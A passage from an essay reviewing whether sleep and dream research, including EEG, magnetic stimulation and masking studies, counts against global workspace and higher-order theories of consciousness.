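The argument against workspace theory starts from NREM dreams. People can report dreams from N2 or N3 sleep even though slow waves continue in frontal cortex. These waves should stop frontal areas from exchanging signals steadily with the rest of the brain. If people can dream despite this disruption, experience does not require a working network of frontal and parietal areas.

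Siclari and colleagues concluded in 2017 that experience in sleep requires activation of the posterior hot zone, regardless of the EEG elsewhere in the brain. Lampros Perogamvros, a member of the team, went further, telling The Scientist by email that the study "demonstrates that consciousness is not supported by a broad frontoparietal network". The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold told the magazine that the data show only that the hot zone is involved in dreaming. He compared the stronger claim to saying that people sign their names with a thumb and index finger, which leaves out the brain's role.

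Stickgold is right that a region can be involved in dreaming without being enough to produce it. Comparing sleep with and without dreams reveals only what differs between them. If experience also needs something that is present in both, such as steady signals from the brainstem, the comparison will miss it. This limitation only partly defends workspace theory, because ignition should happen when there is a dream and not otherwise, so a sensitive enough comparison should find it.

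Siclari and colleagues averaged EEG power over 20 seconds, which may not be sensitive enough to detect an ignition, since one may last only 100 to 200 milliseconds. A slow wave at 1 Hz lasts a second. If neurons are silent for half of that time, they can fire for the other 500 milliseconds, which is long enough for an ignition. At 4 Hz they would have about 125 milliseconds, which is barely enough. Frontal slow waves make a continuous broadcast implausible, but they do not exclude brief ignitions between the silences. A workspace theorist could accept that consciousness is intermittent in this way, because the theory already treats it as a series of separate events, as Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*.

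The published results are also averages over many awakenings. To show that frontal activity is unnecessary, researchers would need at least one dream during which the frontal part of the workspace was not working. The averages do show that people can dream without a drop in frontal slow waves. In the 2026 study by Selte and colleagues, frontal slow activity was higher before dream reports, although frontal measures still helped to predict those reports.

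### The wider dispute about the front of the cortex

Dreams are one part of a longer dispute about whether experience depends on prefrontal cortex. In *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back…?*, Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) argue that the correlates are in the back of the cortex. They regard comparisons within one stage of sleep as the cleanest evidence. Several members of the team, including Boly and Tononi, advocate integrated information theory, but in this paper the team sets theories aside and reviews evidence from injuries, electrical stimulation and brain recordings.

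Boly and colleagues describe a man known as Patient A, who lost most of both frontal lobes in an operation. He later toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists. No one noticed anything unusual for more than an hour, and then only because someone drew attention to him. Boly and colleagues also describe people who stopped speaking and responding to commands after damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Those who recovered typically said they had been conscious but had lacked the motivation to respond.

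Evidence from electrical stimulation is similar. When surgeons stimulate the back of the cortex, patients often see flashes, feel touches or have other specific experiences. Stimulating most of the frontal cortex rarely has such effects, though stimulating the mid-cingulate cortex, for example, can cause intrusive thoughts. Boly and colleagues accept that some frontal regions may contribute feelings of reflection, value or emotion.

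Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied in a companion paper, *Should a few null findings falsify prefrontal theories of conscious perception?* In a passage quoted in *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia*, they say that the literature highlights "prefrontal cortex's essential role in enabling the subjective experience". The disagreement is partly about how to interpret the same findings. For example, people with frontal injuries find it slightly harder to see an image that appears for 16 milliseconds before another image masks it. Boly and colleagues infer that frontal cortex adjusts activity elsewhere without contributing to experience directly. But one would also expect a small loss if frontal cortex did contribute directly and the injury had destroyed only part of it.

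Failing to find a frontal difference in slow activity in dream studies is weak evidence that frontal neurons play no part, unless the method would have detected their involvement. Patient A is better evidence, because surgery had removed a large part of the supposed workspace and he was plainly conscious. A workspace theorist could still reply that the operation spared some frontal tissue and that the remaining long-range neurons were enough.

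Brain injury studies also implicate areas outside the back of the cortex. Solms's patients often stopped reporting dreams after damage deep in the frontal lobes. They were still conscious when awake, so the damage had evidently not destroyed something that every experience needs, though it may have removed something that starts dreams or helps people recall them. Boly and colleagues call such processes "background conditions" because they influence whether an experience occurs without supplying its content. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the posterior view harder to refute, because its defenders can classify inconvenient frontal effects as background conditions. They need a test to distinguish background conditions from processes that supply content, such as whether changing the frontal activity changes what people dream about.

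### Could EEG have missed the workspace?

Defenders of workspace theory can point to the limits of scalp recordings. *The Awakening Brain is Characterized by a Widespread and Spatiotemporally Heterogeneous Increase*, a 2025 study of waking up that used electrodes inside the brain, explains that muscle activity contaminates scalp EEG above about 30 Hz and that scalp EEG shows only roughly where activity comes from. If a small fraction of prefrontal neurons carried the content of a dream, their firing might hardly affect the total signal.

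Siclari and colleagues acknowledge related problems with slow activity. Their method for locating the source of a signal reduces the effect of signals spreading through the head but does not remove it, and it smooths the resulting map. Slow waves also travel across the cortex. Some of the slow activity that seemed to come from frontal areas may therefore have started elsewhere. The blurring also makes the edges of the posterior hot zone uncertain, so it does not favour workspace theory in particular.

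Better recordings would not necessarily help workspace theory. In the Cogitate experiment, electrodes inside the skull did not detect the pair of prefrontal bursts that workspace theorists had predicted. Workspace theorists can reasonably argue that EEG missed the workspace only if they say what a more sensitive method should find.

Workspace theorists could also reply that a workspace need not be frontal. Any group of areas could form one if it made information widely available, and parts of the posterior hot zone have long-range connections. This reply would reconcile the general idea of a workspace with the dream data, but workspace theorists would have to abandon Dehaene's claim that prefrontal neurons also represent every conscious content. They would also have to explain how a posterior workspace differs from the feedback that Lamme considers sufficient for consciousness. One possible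 difference is that a workspace should make a dreamed face available to memory and decision-making, while feedback that stays within visual cortex should not.

The best reply comes from the 2017 results themselves, in which fast activity was higher before dreams in frontal areas too. In the experiment that predicted reports in advance, the ratio of fast to slow activity was also higher before dreams in many posterior areas and in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a part of prefrontal cortex. Dehaene's theory predicts differences in these frontal areas.

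Siclari and colleagues attribute some of this frontal activity to remembering the dream, because it was weaker before white dreams. But fast activity before white dreams did not differ clearly from fast activity before reports of no experience in any part of the cortex, including the back. This result is as much a reason to doubt that posterior fast activity is necessary for experience as it is to connect frontal fast activity with memory. Only slow activity distinguishes the back from the front in this comparison.

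On balance, the sleep data count moderately against the claim that dreaming requires sustained activity across a frontoparietal network. They count much less against a workspace that ignites briefly or one located mainly at the back of the cortex. Workspace theorists have not specified in advance which version applies to sleep, so critics cannot tell which result they would accept as a refutation.

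### Do the two posterior theories make different predictions?

Recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory both fit the posterior result, for different reasons. When neurons in visual cortex repeatedly fall silent, they cannot maintain feedback between higher and lower visual areas. The silences also break the causal links that would otherwise join these areas into one large cause-effect structure. EEG power measures neither the direction in which signals travel nor the causal structure. Selte and colleagues say that their posterior results align with the predictions of integrated information theory, but they fit recurrent processing theory just as well.

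Dreams that consist mainly of thoughts could help distinguish between the theories. Lamme developed recurrent processing theory to explain perception, and it barely covers what happens when someone in N2 is planning the next day without seeing or hearing anything. In the 2017 study, thought-like REM dreams were associated with more fast activity in frontal areas. Boly and colleagues also cite work linking conscious thought to the mid-cingulate cortex in waking, NREM and REM sleep. These findings are easily compatible with integrated information theory, because any area could contribute if it belonged to the main cause-effect structure. Recurrent processing theorists would have to extend their theory to feedback outside sensory cortex, which is possible but would weaken its connection with the back of the brain.

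The theories also disagree about a cortex with many small feedback loops. Suppose feedback continued within each part of the visual cortex during sleep, but the parts hardly influenced one another. If local feedback is enough for experience, the sleeper should experience something. According to integrated information theory, the cortex would contain only small, separate structures and nothing like an ordinary dream. Researchers cannot yet test this properly because Lamme has not specified how much feedback is enough.

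Integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory differ more sharply about a quiet cortex. On the first, neurons that are silent but ready to respond still contribute to experience, whereas the second requires signals that actually travel back and forth. Before white dreams, slow activity at the back of the cortex was low, so the neurons there could probably respond, but fast activity was not clearly higher than before reports of no experience. A follower of integrated information theory might expect this pattern for an experience with little content. The evidence is weak, though, because it relies on failing to find a difference in 20 people, and because white dreams may be ordinary dreams that people forgot.

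Michalak and colleagues asked about a bare sense of being present, or of time passing. Reports of this would be a better test, if they are accurate. Researchers could compare the EEG before these reports with the EEG before reports of complete unconsciousness. If the posterior cortex had fewer slow waves but not more fast activity before reports of presence, that would favour integrated information theory over recurrent processing theory. Workspace theorists would have to explain what the brain was broadcasting, though they could answer that "I am here" is a content.

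### How researchers measure the response to a magnetic pulse

Power shows how active an area is, but not how it affects other areas. Researchers can test that by disturbing the cortex and measuring the response. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) explains that ongoing activity can look similar in conscious and unconscious conditions, while a disturbance tests how far activity can spread and how long the brain can sustain it.

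The best-known measure of this kind is the perturbational complexity index. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes how to calculate it:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head makes neurons in a small patch of cortex fire. An EEG cap records the response for about 300 milliseconds. Researchers average the responses to many pulses so that unrelated activity largely cancels out.
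2. They estimate where in the cortex the response came from and draw up a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if the pulse had a statistically reliable effect there and then, and 0 if not.
3. A program measures how far it can compress the grid, and researchers scale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

The program uses a method called Lempel–Ziv complexity. It reads a string of digits from left to right and ends a piece as soon as the piece is a sequence it has not met before. A string with few pieces is easy to compress. These three invented strings all have 16 digits:

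| String | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 |

A response can therefore be simple in two ways. If it stays near the coil, most of the grid contains zeros. If the whole cortex responds in the same way, the rows repeat one another. The index is high only when many areas respond in different ways.

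In waking people, a pulse sets off activity that spreads widely and lasts about 300 milliseconds, according to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025). In NREM sleep, the early response is larger, but it stays local and fades quickly. *Cortical reactivity and effective connectivity during REM sleep* compared the same sleepers' responses across states. The responses became local and stereotyped in NREM sleep, but in REM sleep, when people usually dream, they were complex again, much as in waking.

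*Segregated brain state during hypnosis* gives 0.31 as the usual dividing line. Values in deep NREM sleep and other states of reduced consciousness fall below it. Values in normal waking lie above it, around the middle of the scale, and values in REM sleep are also above the line. Patients in a vegetative state, who show no behavioural sign of awareness, typically score between 0.19 and 0.31. Patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or inconsistent signs, score between 0.32 and 0.49.

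Researchers chose the index's cut-off because it worked in people whose state they thought they knew, not because they had derived it from a theory. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested a cut-off of this kind on a new group with severe brain injuries. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, but so did four of 11 patients who seemed unresponsive. Those four may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them. Without reports from the patients, the index alone can't show which is true.

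### Magnetic pulses before dream reports

In a 2016 study, Nieminen and colleagues, including Tononi and Marcello Massimini, wanted to separate experience from the other differences between waking and deep sleep. They gave pulses during NREM sleep and then asked the sleepers what they had experienced. Six people completed the study and spent 29 nights in the laboratory. The researchers aimed the pulses at the upper parietal cortex, near the middle of the head, and delivered one about every two seconds. Participants wore earphones playing noise to mask the coil's click.

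After discarding unclear reports and poor recordings, the team had 187 awakenings. Participants recalled an experience after 70, reported a white dream after 39 and reported no experience after 78. The researchers counted white dreams as experiences, so remembering a dream's content is unlikely to explain all their findings. They analysed the last 30 seconds before each awakening.

The response about 200 milliseconds after a pulse was larger when participants went on to report no experience. A larger response is typical of a cortex whose neurons fall silent after being stimulated. The researchers also measured how long the timing of brain waves stayed tied to the pulse. For alpha waves, this lasted a median of 190 milliseconds before reports of an experience and 159 before reports of none, compared with 226 when participants were awake. They found no clear difference for faster waves or for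 waves at spindle frequencies. Responses to pulses given two minutes or more before the awakening did not distinguish the two kinds of report, which suggests that the result reflected the brain's state shortly before waking.

Longer dream reports also tended to follow smaller responses, but the correlation was only 0.21, so the size of the response accounted for about 4% of the variation in length. That result and the one for alpha waves depend on one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would raise the p-value for the alpha result from 0.028 to about 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The main test also appears to have treated each pulse as a separate observation, although up to 14 came before the same awakening. If so, the evidence is less certain than the number of pulses suggests.

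The study still supports the idea that the sleeping cortex responds differently when people are having an experience. It does not show that the perturbational complexity index differs between sleep with and without dreams, because each awakening had too few pulses to calculate the index. Sleep depth could also explain part of the result. Nieminen and colleagues acknowledge that NREM sleep is never completely uniform, and other work has found that larger slow waves before a pulse are associated with larger responses to it. Nieminen and colleagues also stimulated only one posterior region, so they could not test whether frontal cortex responds the same way.

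### Why rivals can accept these results

The index takes its two main ideas from integrated information theory. If the brain's response to a pulse spreads, its areas affect one another, which relates to the unity of experience. If the response varies from place to place, the areas do not all do the same thing, which relates to the richness of experience. But the index does not measure Φ, the theory's central quantity, which nobody can calculate for a brain. It uses only the response to pulses at one or a few places, starting from whatever state the brain is in at the time.

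The index could be high even when Φ is zero. According to integrated information theory, a network in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero, but it could still produce a varied, hard-to-compress pattern if its branches carried signals at different speeds. Brains are full of feedback, so this is no objection to using the index with patients. But a high index value cannot by itself confirm what the theory says about the nature of experience.

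Workspace theorists can interpret the same response as a sign that the cortex can ignite, since ignition also requires activity to spread among distant areas with different functions. Recurrent processing theorists can point out that activity lasting 300 milliseconds almost certainly involves feedback. Nieminen and colleagues, citing Lamme's work, suggest that the shorter alpha response may mean that slow waves mainly disrupt feedback between distant areas.

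If stimulating the cortex during a dream produced a complex response at the back and almost none at the front, the result would count against workspace theory as Dehaene presents it, but the recurrent and integrated information theories could both accept it. Researchers would have to stimulate both frontal and posterior cortex, because activity might reach the front from one site but not from another.

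### Complexity and connectivity in more recent studies

Magnetic pulses are awkward to use on sleepers, so several teams have measured the complexity of ongoing EEG instead. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) proposes one such measure. But complexity in ongoing activity doesn't by itself show that brain areas affect one another, because activity can also be varied when areas are active independently. Averaging the response over repeated pulses helps to isolate what the pulses caused.

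*EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues, 2023) compared awakenings within N2 sleep. The 27 participants got up three hours early and slept in the laboratory that evening, wearing 62 electrodes. EEG complexity fell as NREM sleep deepened, but it did not differ reliably between dreams and no experience. It also did not rise with how vivid, varied or perceptual a dream was. This failed to replicate an earlier finding by the same group that more perceptual dreams had more complexity over the back of the head.

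The study also found no difference between dreams and no experience, but this is less informative because participants reported no experience after only ten of the 99 awakenings from N2. Even if all the awakenings were independent, the difference would have to be about *d* = 0.9 or larger for a comparison of those ten with the 73 dreams to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study is still evidence against the idea that this kind of complexity is a simple measure of how much someone is experiencing.

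Studies of anaesthesia have found a clearer difference, but it is harder to interpret. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a 2026 review, describes three analyses of the same recordings, in which the perturbational complexity index was higher in people who dreamt than in those who did not. But all the dreamers had received ketamine, and the others had received propofol or xenon, so either the dreams or the drug could have caused the difference. *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia* reports that, in rats given ketamine, the capacity for consciousness was associated with activity in posteromedial cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. This fits a posterior account, but rats cannot report dreams, so we don't know whether they were dreaming.

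The review also reports that sedated people who were dreaming had more slow activity in the inner part of frontal cortex than people who were aware of their surroundings, and fewer signals seemed to travel from the front of their brains to the back. For workspace theory, this matters because strong influence from frontal areas does not seem necessary for an experience. But some of these signals may have remained during dreaming, and dreamers have no surroundings to monitor and no task to do, which could help explain the difference.

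A 2026 study led by Nicolas Decat supports the same conclusion. According to the Paris Brain Institute, people had dreamlike experiences both awake and asleep. One awake participant reported ants crawling over her body against a background of crossword puzzles. Bizarre experiences like this were associated with weaker connections between frontal and occipital areas. The strength of these connections evidently does not measure how vivid an experience is, although weak connections might still be enough for a workspace to broadcast information. The study compared different kinds of experience, so it cannot show what happens to the connections when experience stops.

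Munoz-Musat and colleagues studied moments when awake people say their minds are blank, which may be the closest waking equivalent of dreamless sleep. The team, which includes the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache, interrupted 62 people every 40 to 70 seconds during a repetitive task. About 16% of the time, participants said their minds were blank or could not remember what they had been thinking. Frontal and parietal areas shared less information during these moments than when people were concentrating. The researchers suggest that no content had gained access to consciousness, as workspace theory would predict.

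Their other measurements complicate this interpretation. When people's minds were blank, complexity and fast activity were lower at the back of the head but higher towards the front. The lower values at the back resemble the posterior difference in sleep, and integrated information theory also predicts a gap in experience when the brain stops integrating information. But a different measure of connectivity, based on how closely the rhythms of two areas are synchronized, rose instead of falling, so theorists who predict "less connectivity" need to specify the measure in advance.

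EEG averages over large populations of neurons, but researchers can record single cells in animals. *Functional connectivity drifts during sleep* (2025) examined how neurons in different areas of rats' brains influenced one another over periods of a few seconds. Patterns typical of waking and REM sleep also appeared in some stretches of NREM sleep, and vice versa. Connectivity can therefore change within a sleep stage, quickly enough to accompany brief dreams, but without reports from the rats, nobody can tell whether the changes accompany dreams.

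### Recording dreams from inside the brain

Researchers could combine recordings of this quality with reports by studying people with epilepsy who have electrodes implanted in their brains. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review, describes how these electrodes can record single neurons and small populations of neurons in many parts of the brain, including areas deep below the cortex. Most of this work concerns waking perception. Nobody appears to have used implanted electrodes to compare one person's sleep with and without a reported dream.

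Such a study could test the workspace theorists' claim that scalp EEG misses sparse prefrontal activity. Researchers could identify prefrontal neurons that respond when awake patients see faces or places, then wake the patients repeatedly from N2 and look for the same activity just before they report dreaming of a face or a place. If it appeared briefly before these reports but not before reports of no experience, the argument from frontal slow waves would be much weaker, although the activity might still have more to do with remembering the dream than with having it. If posterior neurons responded to the dream's content and well-placed prefrontal electrodes detected nothing, defenders of a prefrontal workspace could no longer attribute the missing activity to the limits of scalp EEG. They could reply that the electrodes had missed the right neurons, since surgeons choose where to put them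 for medical reasons, but this would become less convincing as more patients took part.

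## Whether dreams refute higher-order theories

The sleep evidence against workspace theory comes mainly from NREM sleep, but critics of higher-order theories rely more on REM sleep. REM dreams are often vivid, although the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a likely site of higher-order representations, is less active during REM sleep than during waking. The philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián concludes in *Not a HOT Dream* (2014) that one of the best-known higher-order theories is false.

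### Sebastián's argument

According to David Rosenthal's higher-order thought (HOT) theory, a person consciously sees a red cup only if they also have the thought that they are seeing one. They must not have inferred this from other evidence, as someone might infer from their own behaviour that they are angry. Rosenthal adds that a creature able to communicate can report a mental state if and only if that state is conscious. Sebastián takes this to mean that experience depends on the cognitive access people use to report what they see. An animal without language could have the same access.

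The argument runs as follows:

1. Experience depends on the cognitive access that underlies report.
2. For vision, that access depends on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.
3. So visual experience requires the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (from 1 and 2).
4. People have visual experiences in REM sleep.
5. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is deactivated in REM sleep.
6. So visual experience does not require the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (from 4 and 5).
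7. Steps 3 and 6 contradict each other, so premise 1 is false.

A contradiction shows only that something in the argument is wrong. Premise 4 is fairly safe, since it is hard to keep doubting that people experience their REM dreams. But a defender of premise 1 could reject premise 2 or premise 5, or deny that step 6 follows from premises 4 and 5. That inference depends on what "deactivated" means, since an area can still contribute to a dream if it is only less active than usual, but not if it has stopped working.

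The argument would also threaten theories that don't involve higher-order thoughts, including workspace theory. The philosopher Michael Tye, for example, holds that a state is an experience partly because its content is available for forming beliefs and guiding behaviour. Sebastián argues that this availability is probably the same access that underlies report. In the companion paper *Dreams* (2014), he presents dreaming as an empirical way to settle the wider dispute over whether experience requires cognitive access.

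### The masking experiment behind premise 2

People who see something more clearly usually identify it more accurately, so a brain area that is more active when they see it may only be helping them identify it. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham kept accuracy constant while people's reports of seeing changed.

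Participants saw a square or a diamond, and then a mask that fitted against the contours of both shapes without covering either. They said which shape had appeared, and whether they had seen it or were guessing. As the delay before the mask increased, accuracy fell and then rose again. Lau and Passingham could therefore compare two delays on either side of the low point, 33 and 100 milliseconds, at which participants identified the shape about equally well. Participants more often said they had seen the shape at the longer delay. Brain scans showed more activity in the left mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex at that delay, and Sebastián points out that no other region differed. Rosenthal wrote in 2008 that it was reasonable to explore identifying this activity with higher-order thoughts.

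The result does not show that the activity produces the experience. Ned Block has suggested that opponents of HOT theory would have predicted the same scan results, because a person who says "seen" has made a judgement, and prefrontal cortex could support that judgement while the experience arises elsewhere. Sebastián accepts this, but Premise 2 requires only that the region support the access that the report depends on.

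Even that is doubtful. At both delays, participants used information about the shape equally well to choose between "square" and "diamond", so in one important sense they had equal access to it. The delay affected whether they judged that they had seen it. The experimenters also changed only the timing of the mask and recorded prefrontal activity without interfering with it. Richard Brown's introduction to *Consciousness Inside and Out*, the volume containing Sebastián's paper and the published replies, mistakenly describes them as interfering with the region, which would have provided much stronger evidence.

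It is also disputed whether the participants' experiences differed at all. Signal detection theory separates how much evidence people have from how much they require before they say "seen". For illustration, suppose that the evidence for a shape is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 at both delays. If people say "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds 1, they will say it half the time. If they require 1.5 at the shorter delay, perhaps because the display looks different, they will say it only 31% of the time there, even though the evidence is the same.

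Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight* to test for this kind of bias. The effect disappeared when they measured accuracy with a bias-free forced-choice task, and also when they varied how strict participants were about saying "seen". When they calculated both accuracy and awareness from confidence ratings using bias-free measures, they found no evidence of a gap between the two. They concluded that the original effect was variation in response bias. However, FORRT's atlas of replications lists one later study of the effect, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016, and records it as successful. The two results are compatible if the difference in reports is real but does not reflect a difference in experience. In that case, the scan may have identified an area that helps people decide whether to say "seen", and premise 2 loses most of its support.

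Other evidence links prefrontal cortex with visual awareness, but less precisely. *A little history goes a long way…* describes a patient with blindsight, the ability to respond to things in a blind part of the visual field without reporting seeing them. The patient's prefrontal cortex was more active during conscious perception than during blindsight. The paper also describes monkeys that behaved as if blind after surgeons damaged the frontal and parietal cortex on one side and cut off visual signals to the same areas on the other. These findings suggest that vision needs connections beyond visual cortex. But they only weakly support premise 2 in the form Sebastián needs, because they do not single out the left dorsolateral area and the monkeys' injuries included parietal cortex.

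### How quiet the area is in REM sleep

The evidence for premise 5 comes mainly from scans of blood flow. Sebastián cites positron emission tomography studies from the 1990s by Allen Braun and colleagues and by Pierre Maquet and colleagues. In NREM sleep, blood flow and metabolism fall across the whole brain, by up to 40% compared with resting wakefulness. In REM sleep, overall activity returns to roughly waking levels, and some areas connected with emotion become more active than in waking, but the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex does not recover in the same way. Maquet's team found clearly reduced activity in the left-hand area that Lau and Passingham later identified. Their sleepers stayed in steady REM sleep during the scan and recalled dreams on waking, a check that Braun's study lacked.

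The check matters because researchers often compare dream reports with brain activity measured on a different occasion, then draw conclusions about dreaming from general findings about REM sleep (Horton, 2023).

It is well established that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is less active in dreaming than in waking. But awake people lying in a scanner make plans, hold things in mind and control their attention. The area contributes to all of these activities, and dreamers do much less of them. That difference could account for the entire drop in blood flow, and whatever the area contributes to experience, if anything, could be unchanged.

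Comparing an area's activity in REM sleep with its activity in waking can mislead. According to the scans Sebastián cites, the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus are also less active in REM sleep than in waking, so by the reasoning that leads to step 6, they would be unnecessary for dreams. Yet both belong to the posterior hot zone, where slow activity was lower before dream reports even in REM sleep. An area can evidently be less active than in waking and still change with the presence of a dream.

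A better test of a higher-order theory would compare REM sleep with and without dreams. The 2017 EEG study made this comparison and found more high-frequency activity in frontal areas during dreams. Higher-order theorists who favour prefrontal cortex could cite this result, but it came from only ten people and may reflect recall.

Brain injuries are better evidence for step 6 than the scans are. Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex leaves dreaming largely unaffected, and a destroyed area cannot contribute even at a reduced level. A defender of higher-order theories could reply that the damage usually spares part of the area, or all of it on one side. Sebastián's argument would be stronger if it relied on patients who had lost the area on the left side and still reported visual dreams.

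### Could the remaining activity be enough?

The philosopher Josh Weisberg replied in *Sweet dreams are made of this?* (2014) that enough activity remains in the dreaming brain to satisfy a higher-order theory. Even with reduced activity, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex might still produce a few higher-order thoughts. This would make sense if dreams contained less than they seem to, and Weisberg says his own are not especially vivid. People may add detail to a dream when they remember it, just as they may fill in a half-remembered room.

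In *I Cannot Tell You (Everything) About My Dreams*, Sebastián answers that dreams may seem sparse afterwards only because people forget them so fast. He agrees that people may also embellish dreams in memory, but says the same is true of any report given after the event. His main objection is that the reply requires dreams to be implausibly sparse, because defenders of HOT theory already claim that waking experience contains less than it seems to.

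They make this claim in response to an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people a grid of three rows of four letters. They felt that they had seen all the letters but could name only a few. Yet they could name the letters in any row if a tone indicated that row just after the grid vanished. Block concludes that they experienced all the letters in detail but had access to only some. Defenders of HOT theory reply that people experience most of the letters only as letters of some kind, and that the tone makes the details of one row available. Sebastián argues that if waking experience is already that thin, and dorsolateral activity falls a long way in REM sleep, dreams would have to be implausibly thin.

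This objection assumes that the amount of activity tracks the amount of experience. Sebastián defends this assumption in the original paper, arguing that richer experiences should need more activity because the higher-order thoughts must change more often. But there is no good reason to think blood flow increases with the richness of experience. The thought "I am seeing a crowded street" may take no more energy than the thought "I am seeing a square", and most of the area's waking activity may be unrelated to either thought.

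Another finding is harder for Weisberg to explain. In the 2017 study, fast frontal activity accompanied thought-like REM dreams, not perceptual ones. If prefrontal activity limited how much a dreamer could see, one might expect more of it in the more perceptual dreams. Weisberg could answer that thoughts also need higher-order thoughts to be conscious, so the study compares kinds of experience more than amounts of it. It would help to know whether frontal activity rises with a dream's visual detail when the amount of thinking stays the same.

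### Could the area carry a judgement of confidence?

Matthew Ivanowich (2014) disputes premise 2 in *The DLPFC is not a NCHOT* (neural correlate of a higher-order thought). In his view, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) may be where the brain judges how confident the person should be about which shape appeared. The higher-order thought would be about that judgement and could take place elsewhere. Ivanowich cites a 2004 study by Hauke Heekeren and colleagues, in which the area seemed to weigh signals from sensory areas to determine what a person was seeing, and its activity changed with the difficulty of the decision.

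Sebastián makes three objections. First, people do not seem to need a separate judgement to say whether they saw something. Someone lying on a beach who is asked "Did you see that plane?" can answer from the experience alone. Second, he argues that difficulty cannot explain the masking result, because participants were equally accurate at both delays. Third, if the participants' experiences differed, as Ivanowich seems to accept, something in the brain must have differed too, but the scan showed no difference anywhere else.

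The plane example is not persuasive, because the judgement could be automatic and too quick to notice. The point about accuracy is better, but people can be equally accurate in two conditions and more confident in one. Balsdon and Azzopardi's results also support an easier answer to the last objection than Ivanowich's. If the difference in reports comes from response bias, there was no difference in experience for the scan to detect.

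Weisberg and Ivanowich suggested instead that the scanner could have missed a difference. During the task, participants were also aware of the screen, the noises in the room and their own bodies, so one more higher-order thought might hardly have registered. Sebastián replies that participants were looking straight at the place where the shape appeared and attending to it, so the shape should have been the most prominent thing in their experience. He adds that scientists should judge theories by the data they have, and that a difference too small to detect is speculation. That is reasonable, but the comparison could not have detected an area that produced higher-order thoughts equally at both delays, however sensitive the scanner.

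### Lau's account of dreams as false alarms

Lau can accept premises 4 and 5 and still reject step 6. In a 2008 paper that Sebastián quotes, Lau proposes that the brain has to decide whether activity in its sensory areas is signal or noise. It learns from experience how strong each usually is and sets a threshold for detection. When the activity exceeds the threshold, the person consciously perceives something. Lau calls this a higher-order theory because the decision depends on what the brain has learned about its own sensory states.

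On this account, a dream is a false alarm. Sensory areas are more active in REM sleep than in NREM sleep, but the brain does not raise its threshold to match, so it mistakes noise for something real. As an invented example, suppose that sensory noise in NREM sleep averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. The noise will exceed the threshold about 2.3% of the time. If the average rises to 1.5 in REM sleep and the threshold stays at 2, the noise will exceed it about 31% of the time. The brain would have to raise the threshold to 3.5 to bring false alarms back to 2.3%.

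If the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex sets the threshold, its low activity in REM sleep could be why people dream. It would be working badly, but its decisions would still determine whether a person has an experience. Sebastián concedes that his argument would be invalid if Lau were right, because the area could then be both deactivated and necessary for experience. Lau told Sebastián that the low activity favours his own theory over HOT theory, since the judgements people make in dreams are wrong.

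Sebastián reasonably asks Lau to explain how both more and less activity in the area can lead to seeing. In the masking experiment, the area was more active when people were more likely to say they had seen the shape. In REM sleep it is less active, and people see things that are not there. Perhaps the activity in the experiment came from reaching a decision, while a lasting drop in activity impairs the setting of the threshold, but nobody has tested this in sleepers. Sebastián also doubts that Lau's account can accommodate lucid dreams if the area becomes active again in them, since a working threshold ought to make the dream scene disappear.

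NREM dreams are a further problem for Lau's explanation, which was about REM sleep, because people also dream in N2, when average sensory activity should be low. Lau could reply that only activity in particular areas shortly before the awakening matters. The reduction in slow waves at the back of the brain before dream reports would then indicate stronger sensory signals. This extension fits the data, but almost every other theory is also compatible with that finding.

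Lau still holds that the brain monitors its own sensory signals. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, discuss experiments by Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues on how people decide whether they are perceiving a stimulus or only imagining it. The decision depended on signals that higher regions monitor in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. A failure of this monitoring would naturally explain why dreamers take imaginary scenes for real ones. It is less clear that such a failure explains why they experience the scenes at all, because awake people also experience things they know they are imagining.

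Sebastián does not think that HOT theory can use Lau's reply. Rosenthal's higher-order thought has its own content, such as "I see a square", so the brain area that carries it must do more than filter signals. The reply could work for a theory in which the thought is simply "I see this" and gets its content by pointing to the sensory state. That version resembles the "sparse" higher-order theories that Fleming describes. The distinction between the two kinds of thought is sound, but using it against Rosenthal again assumes that richer thoughts need measurably more brain activity.

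### Higher-order thoughts in other parts of the brain

Defenders of HOT theory could say that higher-order thoughts occur elsewhere in the brain during sleep. Sebastián finds this implausible because the brain would need two areas for the same job, one that works only in waking and another that works only in dreams. He sees no reason for this unless dreams have a function that requires higher-order thoughts, and most theories of dreaming don't give dreams such a function. Revonsuo's theory that people rehearse responses to threats in dreams is an exception, but they could do so with the same brain areas they use when awake.

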